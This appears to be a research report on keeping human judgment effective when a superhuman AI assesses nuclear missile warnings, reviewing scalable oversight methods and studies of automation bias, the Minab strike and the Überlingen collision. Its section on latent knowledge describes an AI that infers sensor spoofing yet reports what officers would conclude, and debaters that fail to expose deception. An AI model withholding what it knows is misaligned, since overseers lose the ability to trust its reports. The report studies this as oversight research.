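If an assessment is too complicated to judge as a whole, people might judge it in pieces. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes this as factored cognition, in which a person breaks a difficult task into smaller tasks that people can complete in a manageable time. In a related proposal, iterated amplification, AI systems help a person answer the smaller questions, and developers train a new system to match the combined result. The new system then helps with harder questions.

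For the 40-missile warning, the parts might include whether each satellite was working, whether the launch sites matched known missile fields, and whether anyone had announced a test. If each answer took 20 seconds, 20 analysts answering five questions each could get through 100 such questions in 100 seconds. A single officer would need more than half an hour.

Errors can add up when people recombine the answers. If a conclusion needs 100 answers to be right, and each is independently right 99 percent of the time, the chance that all of them are right is only 37 percent. The method works much better if the conclusion still holds when a few answers are wrong.

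How well people can check an assessment by splitting it into smaller questions also depends on who chooses the questions. If the warning system chooses them, it might produce 100 questions with clear answers and omit the uncertain one. Officers could write a standard list in advance, but the list could not cover cues they had never heard of. And if the assessment depends on a faint pattern across thousands of signals, people could judge each signal correctly and still miss the pattern.

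Bowman and colleagues saw an informal version of this method. When exam questions had no time limit, participants found it useful to ask for separate facts before asking for help with the whole question, which kept them from adopting a false answer early. They also asked about each answer option separately. Participants tended not to do this when they had only five minutes per question, so officers would probably need the questions ready beforehand.

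Splitting can also be combined with debate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes that two AI systems work together to reduce a disagreement to simpler points that a weak judge can verify. If two warning systems disagreed about the 40 missiles, they might trace the difference to whether one satellite's clock was wrong. An engineer could test that, whereas the officer might learn nothing from hearing both systems argue persuasively. If the remaining disagreement were about the adversary's intentions, the officer would at least know that no sensor reading could settle it.

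### Training on officers' labels

In weak-to-strong training, developers train a strong model on labels from a weaker supervisor and hope it will do better than the labels. Elasky and colleagues write that experiments by Burns and colleagues suggest this can work in principle, because weak supervision can bring out abilities the strong model already has.

In the invented table of 1,000 alerts, officers judged 929 correctly. Suppose a developer trained a new system on all 1,000 judgments. If the 71 mistakes were random, the system might ignore them and learn to tell launches from other events. But if officers regularly mistook one kind of industrial fire for a launch, the system would predict their labels most accurately by making the same mistake, and so would learn which events officers call launches rather than which events are launches.

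This training happens long before a warning, so it takes none of the officer's time, but it also gives the officer nothing to check when a warning comes. All the labels for attacks would have to come from simulations.

### Knowledge that the system does not report

A system may have worked out that something is wrong and still give the answer it was trained to give. In a 2021 report, the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, called the problem of getting such information out of a system "eliciting latent knowledge". In the report's main example, an AI guards a vault that holds a diamond and learns to predict what the security camera will show. If a thief steals the diamond and tampers with the camera so that the picture still shows it, the AI may have the information it needs to infer the theft, but its prediction of the picture will still be correct.

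People could train the AI to answer the question "Is the diamond there?" using cases in which they know the answer, but the AI could learn either of two ways of answering that fit those cases equally well. It might report what it has inferred about the vault, or it might predict what a person watching the camera would conclude. The answers differ only when the camera deceives people, and people cannot label those cases correctly.

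The example also applies to warning sensors that an adversary has spoofed (made to show false data). The table assumes that the system has worked out the truth in every case.

| What is happening | What the sensors show | Answer based on what the system has inferred | Answer based on what officers would conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet night | Nothing | No attack | No attack |
| Attack, sensors working | Missiles | Attack | Attack |
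| No attack, false missiles in the data | Missiles | No attack | Attack |
| Attack, false quiet in the data | Nothing | Attack | No attack |

Training on the first two rows cannot show which way of answering the system has learned. A government could add exercises in which a hidden team spoofs the sensors and later tells the trainers what it did. That would help with tricks the team knew how to perform. But the system might learn only to predict what well-informed officers would conclude, and fail on a trick that was new to those officers.

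A second AI might not help. If developers had trained both debaters, or the system and its critic, to predict sensor data, both might treat the false missiles as real. The officer would then see the two systems agree, even though each had enough information to expose the deception.

Later researchers have studied a narrower and perhaps easier task, detecting interference with measurements. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) argues that real and faked results may differ in structure, and that a system could learn to recognize the difference. The measurements must be detailed, because a single yes or no has no structure to examine. Several sensors would provide enough detail, and one video might too.

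In a real raid, satellites and radars take many measurements of the same missiles, so the times, places and speeds they record have to fit together. An adversary faking a raid would have to make all of these consistent. A detector might pick up a mismatch too small for an officer to see, although a careful adversary could also fake the relations between the sensors. The benchmark paper calls its optimism "quite speculative" and does not assume that reliable detection is possible in every case.

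### Little experience outside research

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield wrote in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026) that there was no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production. Google DeepMind's debate training from August was a research experiment on mathematics problems. Laboratories do not publish everything about how they train their models, so some may use such methods without disclosing it.

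Simpler methods similar to critique are in everyday use. Bodkin and colleagues report that Anthropic relies partly on automatic reviews of the code its AI agents write. Developers can run that code, correct it when it fails, and learn from thousands of failures which reviews to trust. A military that wanted an AI critic for nuclear warnings would have few failures to learn from and almost no published experience with more elaborate critique methods.

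## How people respond to machine advice they cannot check

An officer who has questioned the system, or read a critic's objection to its assessment, still has to decide how much weight to give that assessment. People sometimes follow machine advice more than its accuracy warrants, which is called automation bias, or reject advice that is more accurate than their own judgment, which is called algorithm aversion. Whether a response counts as either error depends on how accurate the machine is. An officer who gives up a correct opinion because a poor system disagrees shows automation bias, but deferring just as readily to an excellent system may be sensible.

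Psychologists have studied these tendencies for decades, mostly in tasks where people could have checked the advice. Their findings may not apply to a warning that nobody can check, so it matters what the participants in each experiment could see.

### Cadets who could check

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public who had done the same task in 2022. The members of the public came from nine countries, were all aged 25 or under and had some university education.

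Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings, wingtips and tail. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, that was right or wrong at random. They could keep or change their answer. In the easier rounds they could check the advice by comparing the aircraft with a guide. In the harder rounds one of the three features was completely hidden, so they could not tell whether the advice was right.

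Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of the easier rounds, and the public did so in 9.0 percent. These percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. Kahn and colleagues also looked only at rounds with wrong AI advice and, after adjusting for differences such as age and experience with AI, estimated 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public. The cadets' training may explain the gap, but the two surveys were three years apart and the groups differed in other ways.

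The researchers left the harder rounds out of this analysis because participants could not have verified the advice in them. That makes sense for measuring how often people miss an error they could have caught, but it means the published comparison does not cover the rounds most like an officer's situation.

Both groups also rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of the easier rounds, according to the paper. This figure is hard to interpret because it counts every round in which the advice was correct and the participant did not switch, even if the participant's first answer was already right. Cadets identified 77 percent of the aircraft correctly during practice. If their first answers were as accurate in the easier rounds, they started out wrong in about 59 of the roughly 258 rounds with correct AI advice. By this rough estimate, they kept the wrong answer in about 30 of those 59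 rounds, or about half.

Cadets switched nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been tested extensively as when told that it was still being tested. The difference hardly affected the public. Kahn and colleagues take this to suggest that cadets match their trust to the evidence. But in the experiment, the advice was equally likely to be right under either label. A superhuman warning system would come with an even more impressive label, and officers would have to rely on whoever had tested the system.

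The experiment could not measure what people do when a system fails to raise an alarm, because participants could reconsider only after receiving advice. It therefore provides evidence about accepting false alarms but little evidence about missed attacks.

### Advice about something no longer visible

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which participants had no way to check a robot's advice. Participants played a drone operator and saw eight images, each for about two thirds of a second, with a symbol marking the people in it as enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say from memory which symbol it had carried. The robot gave its opinion, participants answered again, and then they chose whether to fire a missile. Nobody told them whether they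 or the robot had been right.

The robot's opinions were random. It disagreed with participants half the time, and they usually gave way.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Accuracy of first answers | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

In the second experiment, people whom the robot contradicted ended up less accurate than chance. They rated the robot as better at the task than themselves, although it had told them beforehand that it could make mistakes and they had seen no evidence that it was better. A machine that showed its opinion only as text changed almost as many answers as a humanlike robot did (65.1 versus 67.9 percent), so a text display in a warning center would probably not protect officers from this effect.

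In both experiments, participants also became about 16 percentage points more confident when the robot agreed with them, although its agreement was no evidence that they were right. An officer who already suspects an attack might likewise become more confident if a system raised a false alarm.

Giving way to the robot was a mistake here only because its advice was useless. Suppose it had been right 95 percent of the time, with errors independent of the participants'. When it disagreed with someone who was right 72 percent of the time, the robot would have been right in 88 percent of cases. In those disagreements, a person who always gave way would have been right just as often, while a person who gave way at random 58 percent of the time would have been right in only 56 percent of cases. Giving way at that rate, which was automation bias in the experiment, would then have been algorithm aversion.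 Since participants could not check the advice, their choice depended largely on how sure they felt and how good they thought the robot was. In the first experiment, those who gave way had averaged 49 percent confidence in their first answer, compared with 66 percent for those who held firm.

The participants were university students and online volunteers, and the task was not very stressful. Holbrook and colleagues emphasize that the task does not resemble how armed forces identify targets, and they recommend repeating the study with military personnel.

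### A simulated nuclear crisis

The experiment closest to nuclear warning comes from an undergraduate thesis. It put 113 people in a position like that of Petrov, the Soviet officer who distrusted his satellites in 1983. They read about five fictional crises between the United States and North Korea, each with 25 warning indicators. For each crisis, they had under two minutes to estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first. Two of the three groups also saw a risk assessment that they believed came from an AI trained on military data.

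After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had launched. In the fifth, the indicators suggested little danger, but the AI put the chance of a launch at 67 percent and recommended a first strike.

| Group | Launched in the fifth crisis |
|---|---|
| No AI | 8.8% |
| AI that had been reliable in the first four crises | 31.4% |
| AI that had made one obvious error | 9.1% |

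These participants could partly check the advice, because they could read every indicator the AI had supposedly used. Nearly a third of those with the reliable AI struck anyway. Their trust was based on only four crises, and a system that guessed at random between launch and no launch would get all four right one time in 16.

The third group's result suggests that training could help, since a single visible failure removed the effect. But the failure may have made people trust the AI less without making them better at recognizing its errors. The experiment did not test whether the same people would ignore the AI when it was right and the indicators were misleading. That could be the more common case with a superhuman system, because it might detect preparations that the indicators officers can read do not show. Officers who had learned to trust the indicators over the AI would then miss an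 attack.

No group received the same advice from a human analyst either, and people might have followed an analyst just as readily. The West Point cadets changed their answers about equally often for an AI and for a person. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be a general willingness to take advice when unsure. About two thirds of the participants in the crisis simulation said they had no relevant expertise.

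The thesis also tested two older language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on the crises. Without the AI assessment, neither model launched in any of ten runs of the fifth crisis. With the reliable AI's assessment, GPT-3.5 launched in nine runs and GPT-4 in four. Newer models may respond differently, but a government that used a second model to review warnings would have to test it for the same weakness.

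### Why a better system's errors are harder to catch

A highly accurate system may make its users less likely to notice when it fails. Lyell and Coiera's systematic review, *Automation bias and verification complexity* (2017), found that people consistently made more automation bias errors with constantly accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied, as quoted by Kahn and colleagues in *What is Human in Judgment?*. The review screened 890 papers and kept 40. It found automation bias even among people who had only one task, typically when the task was a diagnosis and the advice was hard to verify.

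A likely reason is that people stop checking when checks almost never find anything. Suppose a warning system handles 1,544 alerts a year, the number of routine conferences NORAD held in 1979, and makes one error in every 1,000. It would make one or two errors a year. If five crews shared the work equally, each would encounter an error about once every three years, so an officer could finish a posting without seeing one.

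The more accurate system would still leave fewer errors overall. If a system makes 50 errors in 1,000 alerts and officers catch half of them, 25 remain, compared with one if a superhuman system makes a single error that officers miss. But the officers would then have contributed nothing, so a government that counts them as a second safeguard would be relying on the system alone.

Lyell and Coiera included only studies in which participants could verify the advice and do the task by hand. They found bias where checking was difficult. It seems reasonable to expect at least as much where checking is impossible, but that goes beyond their evidence. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, participants overlooked prescribing errors when the software gave no alert and acted on alerts that were wrong, but contrary to the pattern Lyell and Coiera found, more complex tasks did not increase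 either kind of mistake. The software's correct alerts greatly reduced prescribing errors, so ignoring it would not have solved the problem. According to the paper, attempts to reduce automation bias, including encouraging people to verify, have had little success.

Expertise only partly protects people from wrong machine advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on medical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms. The radiologists saw suggestions they believed came from a new AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which established trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

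| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists could see the images and were trained to read them, but could not look up the right answer. Even the most experienced rated fewer than half the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. This suggests that even officers with years of experience would catch few of a superhuman system's errors. The figures do not predict how many errors officers would make in total, because such a system would be wrong far less often than 12 times in 40. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) concluded that both experts and novices monitor automated systems too little when they have other tasks to do, and that simple practice does not fix this.

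### People and AI deciding together

If people followed good advice and rejected bad advice, a person with an AI would do at least as well as either alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) tested this in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* by pooling 106 experiments. They measured differences in standard deviations to compare tasks with different scoring systems. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

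People and AI together outperformed either alone by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. The two tasks below used the same experimental design and an equally accurate AI.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

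Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgment over the machine's, while people who are bad at it override the machine in the wrong cases. In over 95 percent of the systems they studied, a person made the final decision, as an officer or a president would. An officer working with a superhuman system would be in the same position as the people judging hotel reviews, except that the machine's advantage in ability would be larger.

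This is compatible with the earlier calculations in which a less accurate officer improves the decision. Those calculations are based on weighting each opinion correctly, which the experiments indicate people usually fail to do.

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their earlier analysis for generative AI, which produces text or images. They used AI agents to search the literature and extract results from 420 papers, nearly all of them absent from the earlier analysis. As before, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever did better, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments tested the AI by itself. The tasks also varied widely and included creative work as well as decisions.

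Gains tended to be larger when people and AI did different parts of a task, though the researchers caution that these experiments may have differed in other ways too. In a warning center, the system could assess the sensor data while officers collected evidence it lacked, for example by calling radar sites.

An experiment with professional radiologists supports this. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that radiologists did no better on average when given an AI's predictions, but did improve when given contextual information that the AI lacked. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight, a form of algorithm aversion, and treated them as independent of their own information, the correlation neglect that Amin and colleagues describe.

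Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless people can correct these mistakes, it is usually best to give each case either to a person or to the AI, and rarely to a person with AI assistance. This advice is meant to produce the best average performance across many patients. It is much less persuasive for nuclear warning, where a single error could start a war and there are too few cases to learn which alerts the AI should handle alone.

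### Judges who overrode an algorithm

Bail judges receive advice they cannot verify when they make their decisions. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied judges in a large American city who decide which defendants to release before trial. An algorithm scores the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again, and recommends release or detention. Judges overrode it in 18 percent of cases. If a judge detains someone, nobody finds out whether that person would have offended, just as a government that goes on alert may never learn whether it deterred an attack.

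Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, to separate good judgment from leniency. The court assigns cases to judges more or less at random, so they could estimate how the defendants a judge detained would have behaved if released. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70 percent did no better than random overrides would have. On average, overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent.

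The other 10 percent of judges beat the algorithm, apparently because they used information it did not have and used it well. In a survey, they put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and finances. The weaker judges were more easily swayed by dramatic events. After hearing a case in which a released defendant had been arrested for serious violence, they detained more low-risk people without becoming more accurate. An officer who had recently been through a frightening alert might likewise believe the next one too readily.

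A government that wanted to select officers who override well would have trouble identifying them. The better judges had no more experience than the others, and the only notable difference in their backgrounds was that fewer had worked in law enforcement. The researchers could tell the two groups apart only because they had many decisions and outcomes for each judge, a record no warning officer will ever have for real attacks.

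Only the judges in these studies made decisions with real consequences, and their algorithm was a simple points system. None of the studies involved serving warning officers or an AI known to be superhuman at its task, so they cannot show how often officers would follow such a system's false alarms or reject its true warnings.

### Rejecting a machine that is right

Algorithm aversion could be as dangerous as automation bias. An officer who distrusts a correct warning may cause the government to miss an attack. Aversion could also contribute to a false launch if an officer alarmed by something else refuses to believe the system's correct report that there is no attack.

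Kahn and colleagues give the USS *Vincennes* as an example of aversion. On 3 July 1988, during a fight with Iranian gunboats, the American cruiser shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

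Official findings support only part of that account. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that Rear Admiral William Fogarty's investigation concluded that the airliner was at 10,000 feet and climbing. The crew had concluded that it was descending. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reports that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledged this mistake among others.

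The identification was more ambiguous. Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* explains that Aegis detected the airliner's civilian transponder signal. But an operator had also picked up a military signal from a plane on the ground at Bandar Abbas, the airport the airliner had just left, and wrongly attributed it to the airliner. Iranian military aircraft were known to transmit both signals, so the civilian one did not rule out a fighter. A sailor checked the flight schedule and found no matching flight, partly because the airliner was late and the sailor had to convert between time zones. The captain then received a report that an Iranian F-14 fighter had taken off.

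On this evidence, the crew misread some correct data and attached other data to the wrong aircraft, but they did not reject a clear identification by a machine. The case is still relevant to nuclear warning because the crew could check the aircraft's altitude and got it wrong in combat. Officers comparing an AI's claims with sensor records during an attack warning could make the same kind of mistake.

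People may be especially reluctant to trust a machine on moral questions. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in military ethical decisions, participants often doubted that a computer could understand right and wrong, and some did not trust it even when they agreed with its advice. One considered the AI "useful for intel" but did not particularly trust it for advice. Officers might similarly accept an assessment that missiles are on the way but resist a recommendation to launch. In Holbrook and colleagues' experiments, people who had first identified a target as civilian were also less willing to change their minds than those who had first identified it as an enemy.

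Training can overcome the urge to intervene. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) describes how US Navy F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the control stick during catapult launches from a carrier. The flight computer sets the angle for a safe climb, and a pilot who tries to correct it makes a crash more likely. The Navy can justify this rule because its carriers launch aircraft all the time and the result of each launch is clear within seconds. A government that told warning officers to defer to an AI in the same way would have no comparable record of real attacks to justify the rule.

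## Pressures on officers and governments to defer

Most participants in those experiments answered only to a researcher. A warning officer also has a deadline, superiors, standing orders and a career, and any of these can make deferring the easier choice, even for someone who weighs machine advice well.

### Minutes spent on checking

Checking a warning uses up the minutes that the warning was meant to save. The 11 checks in the earlier example took 220 seconds. If that time came out of a president's seven minutes, the president would have three minutes and 20 seconds left. If the president had only three minutes, there would not be enough time to finish the checks.

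Checks also look wasteful when a system rarely makes errors. Suppose it makes one error in 1,000 alerts, and officers carry out 11 checks of about 20 seconds each on every alert. They would spend about 61 hours checking for each error, and might still miss it. A commander who wanted a faster process would be tempted to cut the checks first.

AI could also relieve the pressure. Messmer (2025) argues in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* that it could give leaders more time to decide, because it finds patterns faster than people do. But a government could decide sooner instead of using the extra time to check the AI's assessment. Something similar seems to have happened with conventional targeting in 2026.

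### Targeting in the war with Iran

The United States began its air and missile campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026 and hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon used Palantir's data-fusion software, the Maven Smart System, to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons.

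One was a primary school in the town of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children. In March, The New York Times (2026) reported that a military investigation had preliminarily found the United States responsible. According to those findings, officers at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had created the target coordinates from outdated data. The school building had once been part of the military base next door. An analyst noted changes at the site as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database.

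AI's part in the strike is less certain. The Pentagon had not published its findings by 23 October, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). In March, the sources for Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people, not AI. In September, officials involved in the unpublished review gave Bloomberg a fuller account, summarised in Torpey's *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (2026). They said staff fed the site into Maven with other candidates, and it came out as a recommended target for the first day. Some staff relied too heavily on Maven, and some expected it to flag outdated records, though it is unclear why. Palantir said there was no evidence that its software was at fault. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or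 carried out the attack.

The March and September accounts may both be right. People had left the record out of date, and others may then have assumed the software would detect this.

The officials also said that Maven cut work on target lists from hours to minutes, but that the pace of the attack left less time for additional confirmation. The military apparently used the saved time to hit more targets. The software was only one reason for the lack of checks. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and no specialist in civilian harm reviewed the site before the launch. CNN's sources said that officials had also ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

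Another error in the same war did less damage because officials had time to find it. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* retells a CNN report about an analyst who asked a chatbot about a ship's cargo. The chatbot wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons. The analyst put this into a report that looked like any other, and commanders believed it. Aircraft were in the air and boarding teams were preparing when officials checked the report more closely, found the mistake and called off the operation. Officers assessing a missile attack may not have time for such a check.

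### Who takes the blame

An officer who thinks about a possible inquiry has a reason to follow the system, whatever the evidence.

| | The system was right | The system was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Officer followed it | Nobody asks questions | The officer used the best tool available, and others share the blame |
| Officer overrode it | The officer ignored a better judge | The officer was right, but may have broken procedure |

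Even an officer who correctly rejects a false alarm may be punished. Messmer writes that Petrov's superiors officially reprimanded him for not following protocol, although he had correctly judged the 1983 Soviet alarm to be false.

An officer can also be right to override a warning that is probably true. Suppose a well-calibrated system puts the chance of attack at 60 percent, and a false launch would be ten times as bad as a missed attack. Blocking the warning then does far less harm on average than launching. But six of every ten warnings blocked at those odds would be true, so an inquiry that only counted mistakes would find against the officer.

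Responsibility is easier to avoid when a machine has contributed to the decision. Users can blame the machine's recommendation, and its developer can blame the data that the users supplied. After Minab, Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data.

It is hard to say how strongly blame would affect a nuclear warning officer. One Soviet reprimand is weak evidence of how a modern military would treat someone who overrode an AI. An officer who believes that nuclear war may be minutes away also has more serious concerns than a reprimand. Blame probably matters more during the thousands of minor alerts in which officers form their habits, when the worst result of an override is an awkward conversation with a superior.

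### Losing the ability to judge unaided

Officers who leave warning assessments to an AI system get less practice at making them. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, argue that as military systems act more independently, people hand over more of their thinking and engage less deeply with the task. They expect people to defer to more autonomous systems because those systems seem reliable. They present this as a model and do not measure how much skill officers lose.

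In the earlier calculations, an officer whose error rates doubled gave a useful second opinion in a much narrower range of cases. If lack of practice doubled officers' error rates, a government that deferred too early would make deference more reasonable later.

It would also lose the record it needs to compare the two. The Pentagon once had such a comparison for Maven. According to figures published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, the software identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Those figures are weak evidence of how well the current software performs, but producing them required analysts who still worked unaided.

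Officers could maintain such a record by judging some alerts before seeing the system's assessment. But if they judged one alert in ten this way, they would need ten years to cover as many of the system's false alarms as they would in one year of judging every alert. By then, developers would probably have replaced the system several times.

Pentagon policy may make it harder to fund exercises in which officers assess warnings without AI. The Pentagon's January AI strategy (Department of War, 2026) directs budget analysts to review exercises that make no meaningful use of AI, with a view to adjusting their resources. Warning exercises without AI are obvious candidates for review, although they would be one of the few ways to find out whether officers can still assess warnings on their own.

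### Orders that require trust

Standing orders can require officers to trust a system more than its test results justify. For example, an order might allow a high-confidence assessment from the AI to replace confirmation by a second sensor. An officer who followed that order would defer to the AI without judging whether it was reliable.

The January strategy shows how such an order might come about. It lists testing and certification among the areas where officials must remove "blockers", and sets up a board that can waive any requirement not written into law. It also states that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not behave quite as its users intend. The strategy does not mention nuclear weapons, though it refers to classified annexes. The Department of the Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* tells leaders to "dismantle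 barriers" and calls success "not optional". The department includes the Space Force, which runs the missile-warning satellites.

The Pentagon also wants to be able to deploy the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. That would leave very little time to build a track record in missile warning, though it may be sensible for office work, where people can correct mistakes. At the 1979 rate of routine conferences, a new model would assess about 127 alerts in 30 days. If it raised no false alarms, the government could conclude with 95 percent confidence only that the model's false-alarm rate was below about 2.4 percent, which would still allow 36 false alarms a year. Replaying stored data would provide more cases, but few that resembled an attack.

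### The collision over Überlingen

Some orders to follow a machine are well founded. Airline pilots have had such an order since 2003, introduced after a fatal accident in which a machine and a person gave conflicting instructions.

Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system that detects nearby aircraft and, if a collision is close, tells the pilots to climb or descend. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 and a Tupolev Tu-154 were on course to collide near Überlingen in southern Germany. Less than a minute before they would have met, a Swiss air traffic controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Their collision-avoidance system then told them to climb. According to the cockpit transcript in an appendix to the German accident investigators' report (BFU, *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02*, 2004), one crew member remarked that the system said "climb", and another that the controller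 was guiding them down. They descended. The Boeing's pilots also descended, as their own system had instructed. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board.

The collision would not have happened if both crews had followed their systems, but the rules did not clearly require it. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets flight standards, had issued training guidance in 1997 that instructed pilots to follow the system in a conflict (ICAO, 2022). Other documents were less clear. According to MiGFlug's *Überlingen*, a pilots' guide called the system a "back-up" to controllers, which crews could take to mean that the controller came first. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that the investigators criticized ICAO for ambiguous rules that national regulators and manufacturers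 had interpreted differently. They also criticized the Swiss controllers' training and safety management.

ICAO changed its rules in November 2003. The rules require pilots to follow the system immediately, even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Pilots must never maneuver in the opposite direction. The controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports returning to the earlier instruction.

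The investigators had considered letting crews check with the controller first, but concluded that this could use up the time left to avoid a collision. They added that the system makes sense only if all crews comply with it. The two aircraft's systems coordinate, so that if one instructs its pilots to climb, the other instructs its pilots to descend. A pilot who follows separate advice, even reasonable advice, can fly into an aircraft whose crew is following its own system.

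An officer facing a nuclear warning is under similar time pressure, but the other conditions that justify the pilots' rule are missing.

| Condition | Collision avoidance | Nuclear attack warning |
|---|---|---|
| Experience | Crews use the system in everyday traffic, and investigators can study recordings | No real attacks to learn from |
| Failure rate | Regulators can estimate it from flights and tests | Nobody can measure missed attacks |
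| The other side | Its system coordinates with yours | It may be trying to deceive yours |
| Harm from a false alarm | Usually an unnecessary climb or descent | Possibly a nuclear war |
| Competing source | The controller's radar is slower and less precise | The officer may have evidence that the system lacks |

The most important difference between collision warnings and nuclear warnings is how much harm comes from acting on a false one. If an unnecessary climb is one ten-thousandth as bad as a collision, pilots should obey whenever the chance of a collision is above about one in 10,000, even if the system raises many false alarms. But if launching on a false alarm is at least as bad as failing to respond to a real attack, a government should not launch unless the chance of an attack is above one half.

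Whether the system has better information than the person also depends on the case. FlightGlobal explains that pilots should trust their collision-avoidance system over the controller because the controller's radar is less accurate and updates more slowly. A superhuman warning system might similarly be better than an officer at reading sensor data, but it would not have that advantage over an officer who has just learned by telephone that the data came from an exercise.

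Officers could face one of the same problems as the Überlingen crew, who had to work out during the emergency which instruction took priority. This would happen if a government gave officers an AI system without deciding beforehand what they should do when they disagreed with it.

### Rivals who seem to decide faster

A government may drop its own checks if it believes an adversary has already done so. Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, expect states that feel at a strategic disadvantage to accept more risk from AI in return for faster decisions. The January strategy, which covers military AI in general, similarly describes a race in which "speed wins" and calls for measuring how fast the armed forces adopt AI.

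An adversary that decides faster does not leave an officer less time to assess a tactical warning, because a missile still takes about 30 minutes to arrive after launch. It can leave a government less time to act on strategic warning. If an adversary can go from suspicion to attack in an hour instead of a day, a government that waits to confirm signs of preparation may lose its chance to move bombers or leaders to safety. Both governments might then act on less evidence, and each would see the other's haste as a reason to hurry. There is no public evidence that any state has dropped nuclear checks for this reason.

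A government might also remove human judgment deliberately, to make its threats more believable. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) explains why ordinary nuclear threats are weak. A country that carried out a threat against another nuclear power would invite its own destruction, so the target may not believe the threat. The norm against using nuclear weapons makes it even less credible. If a computer would carry out the threat automatically, the target can no longer count on a leader to reconsider.

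Schwartz and Horowitz ran a survey experiment with British members of parliament and the general public. In the scenario, Russia had invaded Estonia and threatened NATO countries with a nuclear attack if they intervened. When Russia had automated the threat, respondents found it more credible and were more willing to back down.

The experiment measured reactions to a written scenario, and a government in a real crisis might doubt that the automation existed or that it would work as announced. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, also called Dead Hand, is a partial precedent. It monitored for a nuclear attack and would pass the authority to launch to a more junior official if it could not reach the leadership. It was meant to guarantee retaliation, but a person would still make the final decision.

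Automating a threat can also lead a government to defer to a machine's warning, because some system has to determine whether the adversary has done what the threat was meant to deter. An officer who could override that system would make a false alarm less dangerous but the threat less convincing. A government that cared most about making the threat convincing would therefore have a reason to remove the officer, even if the officer's judgment was better than the machine's.

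### Caution about AI and about nuclear weapons

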